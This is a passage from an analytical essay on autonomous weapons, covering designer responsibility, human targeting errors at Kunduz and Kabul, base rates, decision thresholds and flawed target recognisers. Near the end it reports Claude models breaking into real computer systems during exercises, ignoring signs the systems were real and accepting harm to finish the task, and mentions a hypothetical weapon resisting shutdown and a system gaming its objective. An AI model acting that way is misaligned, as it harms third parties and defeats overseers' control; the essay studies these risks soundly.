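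This does not make designers responsible for every killing. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898. More than 40 years later, German killing squads used it to murder Jews and others in the Soviet Union, and Forge thinks we cannot hold Mauser responsible for those murders. Forge thinks a designer is responsible for particular killings if she had reason to believe that her weapon would be used in the conflict where they happened. Yet he also says that Mikhail Kalashnikov is among those responsible for the use of his rifle against East German protesters in 1953, which Kalashnikov could not have foreseen when he began work in 1941. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, unless Forge is saying only that Kalashnikov was responsible for supplying the means.

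Forge concludes that nobody should design weapons. Building tanks to fight Nazi Germany was justified, but armies can copy a design for decades, and Soviet forces used the same type of tank to crush the Hungarian uprising of 1956. A designer cannot know that every use of her work will be just. Galliott replies that people with the skill to reduce harm have a duty to use it. If careful engineers withdraw, less careful ones may take their place. He would like careful engineers to build weapons that abort an attack when they recognise the Red Cross symbol. Forge answers that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy.

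Galliott seems right that refusing to take part is not always the best way to protect civilians. But he goes too far when he says that designers cannot escape responsibility for a weapon that runs out of control, because they know this is theoretically possible. Like Himmelreich's standard of foreseeability, this test for blame is too weak because almost any failure is theoretically possible.

However, designers of autonomous weapons have more to answer for than Mauser did, because he had no say in whom soldiers would aim at. Oimann points out that autonomous weapons blur the line between designers and users, because developers make some of the decisions about targets that users once made. Someone who writes a target profile helps decide what kinds of people or objects the weapon will attack. Forge admits that his theory does not help determine whether such a designer is responsible when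 the weapon wrongly selects particular civilians.

### Five people who each act reasonably

So many people make these decisions that it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands. Suppose an army wants a drone that attacks pickup trucks carrying mounted guns:

- The **specifier** requires 97 of every 100 trucks that the drone attacks in open desert and daylight to be armed.
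- The **data labeller** sorts photographs of trucks. Her instructions come from an earlier system that warned convoys of danger, and tell her to mark a long metal tube as a gun if she is unsure. Nobody has told her that the new system will fire.
- The **engineer** trains the software on her labels after a routine check finds them consistent.
- The **tester** tries the drone in the desert on armed trucks and empty ones, as the specification requires, and it passes.
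- The **buyer** reads the test report and orders the drone for a dry farming region. He knows that well-drilling crews there carry pipes on their trucks, but nothing in the report suggests that pipes will confuse the drone.

The drone then kills a drilling crew. All five people helped cause the deaths, but none chose to attack well-drillers. The labeller knew how doubtful tubes in the photographs were labelled, and the buyer knew about the pipes, but neither had a reason to consult the other. One could argue that the engineer should have read the labelling instructions. Still, in a large enough programme, knowledge can be split up like this without anyone being careless.

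This case falls between the two that Robillard allows for when a weapon is not an agent. The deaths were not a genuine accident in his sense, because anyone with both pieces of information could have foreseen them. But none of the five knew or should have known that the deaths would happen. Robillard recognises that any collective undertaking can produce results its members did not intend, and gives the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the BP oil spill as examples. He is right that the drone's autonomy did not create the problem, but the crew's families may still have nobody to blame.

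Oimann argues that this differs from a responsibility gap because we can still hold the group responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be a moral agent, so it makes sense to look first for a sixth person whose job was to make sure that the labeller's information reached the buyer. If the army gave nobody that job, the people who organised the programme may be at fault, since failures of this kind are well known.

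Whoever runs the programme should also look at how risks add up. If each of the five steps has an independent 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance of at least one defect is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. Each worker may be reasonable in accepting a 2 per cent risk, but the person running the programme has to decide whether nearly 10 per cent is reasonable for the weapon.

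Voting can make it harder to tell who is responsible, even when everyone has the same information. Suppose a board of three officials votes separately on whether a drone identifies targets well enough and whether operators can reliably recall it. The drone should enter service only if the answer to both questions is yes. One official answers yes to both, another answers yes only about targets, and the third answers yes only about recall. Each question gets two yes votes, so the board approves the drone, although two of its members think it should stay out of service.

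*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about collective decisions. To avoid both a responsibility gap and fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different parts of the outcome, a procedure must let one person determine the decision. Giving one army officer the final say would make it clear who approved the weapon, but it would not make her blameworthy if she had taken proper care.

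### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze, like Kiener, thinks people can owe something to a victim's family without deserving blame, and applies this to designers. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it means to be a parent.

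Goetze calls the relationship between designers and their systems moral entanglement, meaning that it is unclear where the designers' own agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. Designers are entangled even with a system that learns, because they choose the data, set the goals for training and decide when it is finished. After a wrongful killing, they should apologise, offer compensation if they can, and explain what happened. They should also correct the system and review how they built it, or perhaps give up military work altogether.

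Goetze's explanation is less convincing when it makes the strength of the duty depend on how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer should not owe a family less because she cares little about her job. Goetze's better reason is that computing professionals are often in the best position to anticipate and correct harm.

In the drilling crew's case, this would give the five people different duties. The labeller may owe the investigators little more than an account of her instructions. The engineer can find out why the drone mistook pipes for guns, and the buyer can stop using it and press the army to compensate the families. If they publish what they learn, the next team to build such a drone will have much less excuse for making the same mistake.

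## What the record shows about human and machine errors

Arkin's low opinion of soldiers' conduct rests partly on a survey by a US Army mental health team in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team mainly studied stress, but commanders also asked it to look at how troops treated civilians, which no earlier survey in the series had done. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone.

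*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the soldiers' answers in more detail, along with those from a second survey a year later.

| Soldiers who said that they or their unit had done this, or that they would do it | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
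| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of the unit ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 44% | 41% |

HuffPost reported a higher figure for 2006, with a little more than half of soldiers and fewer than half of marines saying they would report a killing or wounding. On either figure, many troops did not say they would report it, but the question used a five-point scale, so some of them may have been undecided. The Sun Journal reported that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

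These figures do not describe the whole army. Officials told HuffPost that they had chosen the units with the most combat. *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, by Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, says that the team posted the forms to Iraq, where the units' own mental health staff handed them out. The U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), the report on the second survey, says that local medical staff and commanders picked the companies and soldiers, that the 2006 team had sampled in almost the same way, and that nobody had validated the ethics questions. For these reasons, the report compares one year with the next and does not estimate how common misconduct was among all US soldiers in Iraq.

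The forms were anonymous, but some soldiers probably hid what they had done. The table also counts people instead of acts, so a soldier who kicked one civilian counts the same as one who kicked a civilian every week. None of these questions covered shooting a civilian by mistake. The survey supports Arkin's claim that many soldiers tolerate abuse, but it provides no rate of wrongful attacks to compare with a machine's.

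Heller doubts that training can do much to reduce soldiers' biases, but it may do more to improve their conduct. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in one brigade led 60- to 90-minute discussions based on clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed three months after. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may only have learned which answers their officers wanted. The fighting may also have eased, which would matter because heavy combat was the best predictor of misconduct.

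### Mistaken identity in Afghanistan

Soldiers who mean to obey the law also kill civilians. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan were caused by misidentification, in which troops aimed at civilians they mistook for the enemy. The other common cause was an attack on a real target that also harmed civilians nearby.

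The girls cutting grass with sickles are one of CNA's cases. In another, from February 2010, US snipers who had just helped Afghan troops fight off an attack saw a man in a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. They shot him when he climbed out, and he turned out to be a local farmer.

Later that month, in Uruzgan province, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the same video at another site told the crew that children were present. The analysts could not contact the troops on the ground directly, and those troops never learned of the warning. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, killing or wounding 23 civilians.

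Better recognition software might have saved the farmer. In Uruzgan, people had already recognised the children, but that information was lost before it reached those who needed it.

By CNA's figure, a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would have prevented only about half of the casualties, and it could still have hurt bystanders. Because the figure is a share of casualties, it doesn't show how often soldiers misjudge a possible target. Calculating that error rate would also require a count of the times they looked at a civilian and correctly held fire, which CNA does not have.

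Armies can reduce these errors without autonomous weapons. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilians and used surveillance to learn what normal daily life was like in an area, so that troops were less likely to mistake it for a threat. CNA found that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission. Anyone who argues for an autonomous weapon should therefore compare it with a force that already takes such measures.

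### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Its crew was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops and meant to hit a Taliban-held compound about 400 metres away. CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, reported in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* that investigators had found at least 30 deaths. Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2016), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counts 42, including 14 of its staff.

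The mistakes began before the gunship reached the city. It had taken off in a hurry for a different task, so the crew had no briefing and did not know that a hospital was nearby or that it was on the no-strike list, the military's register of places it must not attack. Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015) adds that a computer fault left the crew unable to send video or electronic messages. The crew then believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved out to an orbit eight miles from the target, where their aim was less accurate.

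General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters what happened next. From that distance, the coordinates of the Taliban compound led the gunship's targeting system to an open field. The crew looked for a building near the field that matched the description they had from Afghan forces, and chose the hospital. When the gunship came closer, the system pointed to the correct compound, but the crew trusted the description and went back to targeting the hospital. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

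A simple program could have caught that last mistake by comparing the coordinates with the list and sounding an alarm. It would have needed neither artificial intelligence nor control of the gun, because MSF had given the Americans the right location and someone had entered it correctly. A working data link might also have helped.

Better cameras would probably have made less difference. According to CENTCOM, the hospital had no recognised medical emblem that the crew could readily see at night. Software that searched for a building matching the description might also have picked the hospital. But a weapon that followed the corrected coordinates would have gone to the right compound, so here people overrode a machine's correct output.

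The gunship began firing at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff started calling US officials at about 2:19, but the message had to pass through several levels of command, and the firing did not stop until about 2:38. Without a faster way to receive such a message, an autonomous weapon could have gone on firing just as long. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) recommends written procedures for using the no-strike list, backup communications and a shared picture of the battlefield, all of which an army would need whether or not its aircraft had crews.

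### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone in Kabul hit the car its crew had aimed at. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces had intelligence that another attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed a white Corolla for about eight hours and destroyed it in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

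Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He attributed the strike to errors in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The people watching Ahmadi expected a bomber, so his ordinary errands looked like preparations for an attack. The New York Times found that containers they had seen him load into the car held water.

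He was driving a white Corolla, so software that recognised white Corollas perfectly would not have saved him. A camera could not have shown whether the closed containers held water or explosives. This is a problem for Heller's view that the law mostly depends on what people can be seen to do, because the contents were what mattered. A program trained on earlier bombings might have rated the errands as suspicious for the same reasons that the people did.

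Software might have been more useful in the last moments. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, which Said thought was easy to miss at the time. A program that checked every frame for people could have alerted the crew, who might then have waited. Said also recommended measures against confirmation bias, such as assigning a team member to challenge the group's assumptions. That person might have asked what else a man with several containers could be carrying.

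### What is known about machines

Public inquiries into errors by targeting machines are much rarer, but CNA describes a fatal case from the invasion of Iraq. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot air-defence unit was tracking two US Navy jets returning from Baghdad. An American early-warning aircraft had identified them as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that report with its own tracks and classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. The operator, who had not checked the available information, ordered the launchers into operating mode. The system fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. CNA lists air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, so it ought to be one of the easier settings for such a machine.

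Few public figures directly compare how well people and machines recognise targets on the ground. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Machine vision has improved quickly since then. The figures also leave out how often the analysts or the software mistook something else for a tank.

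Reports from Ukraine mostly measure how often drones hit their targets, rather than how often they choose the wrong ones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to about 70 or 80 per cent. The gain comes from drones that keep going when they lose contact with their operators, so it is little evidence of whether they can tell a soldier from a farmer. The most detailed reports from 2026 concern single attacks, such as the one on the filling station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators may learn from the wreckage what a drone was built to look for, but they cannot work out from one attack how often such drones choose the wrong target.

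Even a good accuracy rate can be misleading. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that a weapon must recognise both its targets and the people and objects that are not targets. Developers have to train and test it for both, and Bo argues that in practice they do not always do so. Many states acknowledge that it is still difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting.

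An average error rate can also hide who suffers from the errors. Bo cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three facial recognition programs. All three were far more accurate with men's faces than with women's, and generally more accurate with lighter skin than with darker skin. A weapon could likewise have an excellent overall record and still be dangerous to people who carry long tools.

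Armies and manufacturers seldom publish the numbers outsiders need to judge a weapon, such as how often it attacks something that is not a target, how that rate changes with weather and terrain, and what decision threshold it was using. They have good military reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who learned that a drone was unreliable in snow would move when it snowed. But the public then has to take a weapon's accuracy on trust from the people who built or bought it.

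States have not agreed on how much error to tolerate either. Bo finds no settled answer to whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate, and so unlawful everywhere, if it were wrong half the time, or only if it were wrong 70 per cent of the time.

### How a more accurate machine can kill more civilians

Suppose an army is looking for combatants in a district where 50 of every 1,000 people are combatants. A machine flags 95 per cent of the combatants and 5 per cent of the civilians. A human flags 90 per cent of the combatants and 10 per cent of the civilians. The table gives the average result for every 1,000 people screened.

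| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 47.5 | 45 |
| Civilians flagged | 47.5 | 95 |
| Combatants missed | 2.5 | 5 |
| Civilians as a share of everyone flagged | 50% | about 68% |

The machine does better on every line, yet half of the people it flags are civilians. As with the gun detector, the reason is that targets are rare: there are 19 civilians for every combatant. In general, if *b* is the share of people who are combatants, *s* the share of combatants flagged and *f* the share of civilians flagged, then the share of flagged people who really are combatants is

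*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If half of the people in the area were combatants, 95 per cent of those the same machine flagged would be combatants. A test against an enemy army in open country can therefore make a weapon look much safer than it would be in a town. The machine would have to flag no more than about 0.56 per cent of civilians in this district, roughly a ninth of its present rate, for 90 per cent of the people it flagged there to be combatants.

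Software can also screen far more people than a human can. If the human screens 1,000 people and the machine screens 10,000 in similar districts, the human flags 95 civilians and the machine flags 475. The machine is half as likely to flag a given civilian, so it flags more civilians in total once it screens more than twice as many people.

If the army attacks everyone who is flagged, the machine leads to five times as many wrongful attacks as the human, despite its lower error rate. The army could avoid this by screening fewer people or requiring more evidence before attacking. Whether the machine saves lives overall also depends on how the army would have fought without it. If the army would otherwise have shelled all ten districts, the machine might still save lives.

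### The missing human baseline

The figures in the human column are invented, and Bo doubts that anyone could replace them with real ones. She argues that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that without a clear benchmark for human decisions a meaningful comparison may be impossible. She also objects to the comparison in principle, because distinction and proportionality require judging context as well as classifying objects. Many errors also arise from people and machines working together, so it can be hard to attribute them to one or the other.

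Heller calls the lack of benchmarks a legitimate concern. He replies that although psychologists cannot reproduce combat exactly, because they are not allowed to kill their subjects, their experiments still indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes. He adds that extensive statistics exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. Accuracy matters because, to spare civilians, a soldier must hit the combatant he aims at as well as identify him correctly.

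The experiments don't give a rate of wrongful attacks in a real war, and shooting statistics measure missed shots, which are a separate kind of error. The snipers in Afghanistan hit the man they aimed at, but he was a farmer. Bo therefore seems right that no sound baseline exists yet.

Armies could still build a baseline from the video, radio recordings and strike reports they already keep, counting correct decisions as well as mistakes. Bo's objection also fits Heller's position better than either of them suggests, because Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use an autonomous weapon. If that state cannot say how often its soldiers err in a given kind of fighting, it cannot show that the weapon does at least as well, and by Heller's standard it may not use the weapon there.

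### What a fair trial would measure

CNA proposes that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target, counting both civilians and friendly forces. It suggests that if an autonomous weapon made fewer of these mistakes, using it might count as one of the feasible precautions that the law requires.

A trial of this kind should give soldiers and machines the same scenes, with the same sensor data and the same time to decide. The scenes should come from places that the machines' developers have never seen, and should include bad weather, surrendering and wounded fighters, farmers with tools, and opponents who are trying to deceive the sensors. Civilians should be as common as in the real operation. Some of the soldiers should be tired, as soldiers in war often are, but they should also have the cheap aids that an army could give them anyway, such as an automatic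 check against the no-strike list. Otherwise the machines might do better for reasons that have nothing to do with autonomy.

The evaluators would need to record how often each side attacked a civilian, missed a combatant or held fire because it was unsure. They should report these results separately for each setting and for different groups of civilians. They should also estimate how many attacks the army would make with each weapon.

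Such a trial would have to be large. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent attacks, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it wrongly attacks civilians in fewer than 4 of every 1,000 attacks, they would need about 750 attacks in a row without a mistake. They would have to repeat this for each kind of setting in which the army wanted to use the weapon.

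The trial should also measure harm, not just obedience to rules. CNA cites a study that found early self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not allow for bad driving by humans. A weapon could follow every rule in its program and still kill people who behaved in ways its designers had not expected.

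Evaluators would have to keep counting deaths after the weapon entered service, and the army should not be the only one doing so. In Kunduz, the official investigation found at least 30 dead, and MSF later counted 42. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon defended the attack for more than two weeks before admitting that the dead were civilians. Without independent scrutiny, that strike might have been recorded as a success.

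## Whether a trained weapon does what its designers chose

Robillard claims that a programmed weapon only carries out choices people have already made. This is easiest to accept when those people wrote the choices down. If a Harpy attacks the wrong radar, for example, investigators can look up the matching entry in its signal library and ask who put it there.

Written instructions can be disastrously wrong and still be easy to trace. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reports that the building had once stood inside the perimeter of the adjacent naval base, and that people briefed on the early findings blamed coordinates based on outdated intelligence. If they are right, the missile hit the location people had set as its target.

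Engineers who build a weapon that learns collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match theirs. They do not write the rule for recognising a target themselves. Training produces what is in effect a policy, which gives a response to every image the weapon might receive, including those no engineer has seen. Sparrow and Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning in use. But even if the engineers stop the learning before the weapon leaves the factory, they may not know everything the policy contains.

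### What people choose when a weapon learns

People still make many choices about such a weapon, starting with the classes of things it can recognise. The drone that killed the drilling crew had a class for pickup trucks with mounted guns. If its designers gave it no class for trucks carrying pipes, and no way to label an object "unknown", it had to classify the crew's truck as either armed or empty.

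Designers also choose the training data and the labels. Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation by the magazine +972, describes how Israeli intelligence officers built Lavender, a decision-support system. It learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members from photographs, phone data, patterns of communication and social media connections, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100. The training data also included some civil defence workers. If the engineers labelled them as militants, the software would have learned to give high scores to people who live and communicate as civil defence workers do. Bo mentions that regularly changing one's phone number can also count towards being classified as a combatant. Somebody decided that this was suspicious, although people in a war have many reasons to change their phones.

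Training improves a system's score on a measure called the objective. If engineers reward every correct answer equally, training penalises mistaking a drilling truck for a gun truck no more than missing a gun truck. An objective can also leave out most of what its designers care about. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that must reduce the enemy's presence, which its designers measure by the sound of gunfire. The weapon attacks building sites and firework displays because that also makes the area quieter. Its designers would be appalled by these attacks, even though they chose the measure that led to them.

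The next steps are testing the network and setting limits on its use. Colijn and Podar note that data scientists commonly split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Such a test shows how well the network handles data like its training data, but is weak evidence of how it will perform in a different country or season. Designers can make up for this by stating where the weapon may operate, but only if they know which differences matter. Finally, someone sets the decision threshold.

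### The value judgement in a decision threshold

Suppose the weapon has found someone who may be a combatant. Let *p* be the probability that he is one, *B* the value placed on striking a combatant and *H* the harm placed on killing a civilian. The expected value of attacking is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

If holding fire counts as zero, attacking is better whenever this sum is positive, which is whenever

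*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If *H* is nine times *B*, the threshold is 0.9. If *H* is ninety-nine times *B*, it is 0.99.

The formula also implies that a threshold of *t* makes sense only if *H* is *t*/(1 − *t*) times *B*. An engineer who raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 therefore raises the implied harm of killing a civilian from four to nineteen times the value of striking a combatant. She sets this ratio even if she never thought about it and picked 0.95 because it is a familiar number.

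*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites +972's report that the Israeli military considered Lavender's apparent error rate of 10 per cent tolerable. Anyone who thought it worthwhile to attack everyone on a list with that error rate, without further checks, would have to believe that killing a civilian is at most nine times as bad as striking a militant is good.

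The ratio can also enter through the labels, where it is much harder to notice. The drilling crew's labeller marked doubtful tubes as guns because her instructions came from a convoy-warning system. Whoever wrote them had good reason to favour false alarms, since in that system a false alarm does little harm and a missed gun may get people killed. But a network trained on her labels could assign pipes a very high probability of being guns, and then even a strict threshold would not have saved the crew.

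This model of a design choice is deliberately simple and ignores bystanders. If a combatant who escapes is likely to kill someone, the loss from letting him go, *C*, also counts in favour of attacking, and the threshold falls to *H*/(*H* + *B* + *C*). If the weapon can wait and look again, holding fire is worth more than zero and the threshold should rise.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions of the law tend to treat the required certainty as a threshold, the point at which an attacker is "certain enough". They offer formulae for thinking about uncertainty but warn against using them to make targeting decisions mechanical. According to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, US policy on strikes against terrorist suspects has required "reasonable certainty" that the approved target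 is present and "near certainty" that no civilian will be hurt. An officer can interpret those words case by case, but somebody has to translate them into a number for software to use.

The model also lowers the threshold for attack when the target is more valuable, which fits poorly with the law. If *H* stays the same and *B* doubles, a threshold of 0.9 falls to about 0.82, so a weapon targeting generals would attack on weaker evidence than one targeting privates. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it does not relax this rule for valuable targets.

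### When the stated confidence is wrong

The formula requires the true probability that someone is a combatant, but a weapon has only a score. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of identifications with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors cope with new settings, warns that calibration often fails when the setting changes. Calibration may fail for some classes of object and not others.

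Engineers can correct bad scores if they have enough images whose contents they know. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a network that looked for vehicles in images. Its scores were too close to zero and one, and a mathematical adjustment brought them into line with the results. But the adjustment works only while conditions resemble those in the images the engineers used.

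Suppose designers set a threshold of 0.95 because they think killing a civilian is nineteen times as bad as striking a combatant is good. An army uses the weapon in a snow-covered town, where identifications with a score of 0.95 are right only 70 per cent of the time. Of every 100 attacks at that score, 30 hit civilians, instead of the 5 the designers expected. Attacking on those odds makes sense only to someone who thinks killing a civilian is at most about 2.3 times as bad as striking a combatant is good, and nobody involved thinks that. The software still uses the designers' threshold, but that threshold no longer has the effect they chose it for.

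*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the US Air Force found a larger discrepancy in an experimental target recogniser. The software first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the software was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson said the trouble was that "we fed it the wrong training data", and did not blame the algorithm.

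That test took place in 2021, and recognition software has improved greatly since, but false confidence is still a problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes they receive differ from those in training, and may give a high score to the wrong class. Some methods try to estimate a detector's accuracy in the field from its own scores, but they assume that a given score means what it did in training, which may no longer be true. An army therefore can't rely on a weapon's scores to show when they have become unreliable.

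New conditions can also cause a detector to miss things. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one set of street scenes and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. For a weapon, missing a tank is a safer mistake than detecting one that isn't there, but detecting the tank and missing a child standing next to it is not.

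### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network may fail in a new place because it learned to recognise something other than the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with radar images of the ground. A modern network correctly identified 99 per cent of the vehicles in a standard collection of ten military types. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground without the vehicle, and retrained the network. It still got 73 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. On a newer collection of forty civilian vehicles, it got 63 per cent right with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

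The result fits earlier work by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to work out which parts of a radar image a network relied on. The eight networks they tested were right about 93 to 98 per cent of the time, but drew between 27 and 50 per cent of their evidence from the background.

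Engineers trained these networks to name the vehicle in each picture. Each type of vehicle happened to have a slightly different background, so the networks learned to use the ground as well, though nobody had told them to. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) gives such accidental patterns as one reason why recognisers do worse outside standard conditions.

Shaya also trained a network on vehicles in two simple landscapes. It was right 97 per cent of the time on new pictures from those landscapes, but only 23 per cent among factories, city streets and woods. Hiding the background raised the lower figure to 31 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

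These figures show that a network can pass its designers' test and still have learned something they did not intend. They are not the error rates of a weapon, because telling forty civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry. A weapon's designers choose the training pictures and the objective, and they decide to trust the test, but if the weapon then bombs a farm lorry because of the soil it is parked on, it is hard to describe that as carrying out their choice.

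Another of Shaya's experiments shows how a different choice could have limited the damage. The network was trained on images of thirty types of vehicle from two angles and ten types from only one. When Shaya tested it on those ten from the other angle, it mistook most of them for one of the other thirty if the two angles were far apart. At the widest gap, 45 degrees, this happened with about 90 per cent of the pictures. The network had no way to answer "unknown". The people using a radar know the angle from which each image is taken. Shaya proposes comparing that angle, for each type of vehicle the image might show, with the nearest angle from which the training data include that type, and sending the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. Designers could write this limit into a weapon as an ordinary rule, without understanding more about what the network has learned.

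### What designers could have foreseen

Researchers pointed out the problem with backgrounds in 2004 and 2005, using the same collection of military vehicles. Shaya's checks take two extra training runs. A designer who skips them today cannot plausibly claim that failure in new terrain was unforeseeable, even though she could not have known which lorry the weapon would hit. Designers can also foresee changes over time. Colijn and Podar note that uniforms may change during a long war, making a weapon worse at recognising combatants even if its software stays the same. Designers can plan for this by setting a date after which the army must test the weapon again.

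Colijn and Podar conclude that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons. This goes further than their evidence, much of which consists of imagined scenarios. In one, a weapon resists being switched off, but this would not apply to a network that only sorts images, because it has no plan that switching it off would interrupt.

Software that pursues a task over many steps is more worrying. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to do harm to complete the task. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour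 this serious, and it could not find a single cause in the training.

The models had been told to attack something in the exercises, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. General-purpose language models are also very different from the software in a Harpy. But Anthropic had trained these models to behave well and tested them at length, and they still behaved in ways it did not want. An army that let such a model direct a weapon should expect some behaviour that the model's designers neither chose nor found in testing, so it could not treat the first such incident as a complete surprise.

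### How much failure is acceptable

No test will remove every error, so someone has to decide how many to accept. Simpson and Müller use a bridge to explain the idea of a tolerance level. Its engineer might have to build it to last 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees, under vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a permitted load because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry onto it, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

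For a drug, the tolerance level is a rate. Suppose that no more than one in 1,000 people who take mefloquine, a malaria drug, should suffer hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is within that limit, so regulators have to count cases across everyone who takes it. Simpson and Müller think the company may owe the patient compensation, since it knew its product could cause serious harm. It may still be blameless for selling a drug that does enough good to justify the risk.

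Both kinds of limit apply to autonomous weapons. Public authorities must set a proper tolerance level and check that the weapon meets it, engineers must build the weapon to that level, and commanders must use it only in the conditions it was built for. If a civilian dies because one of them failed to do this, that person is to blame. If they all did what morality required, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller imagine a tolerance level that allows a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. An army that attacked 10,000 combatants with it could expect to also attack about 100 civilians, and nobody would be to blame for them.

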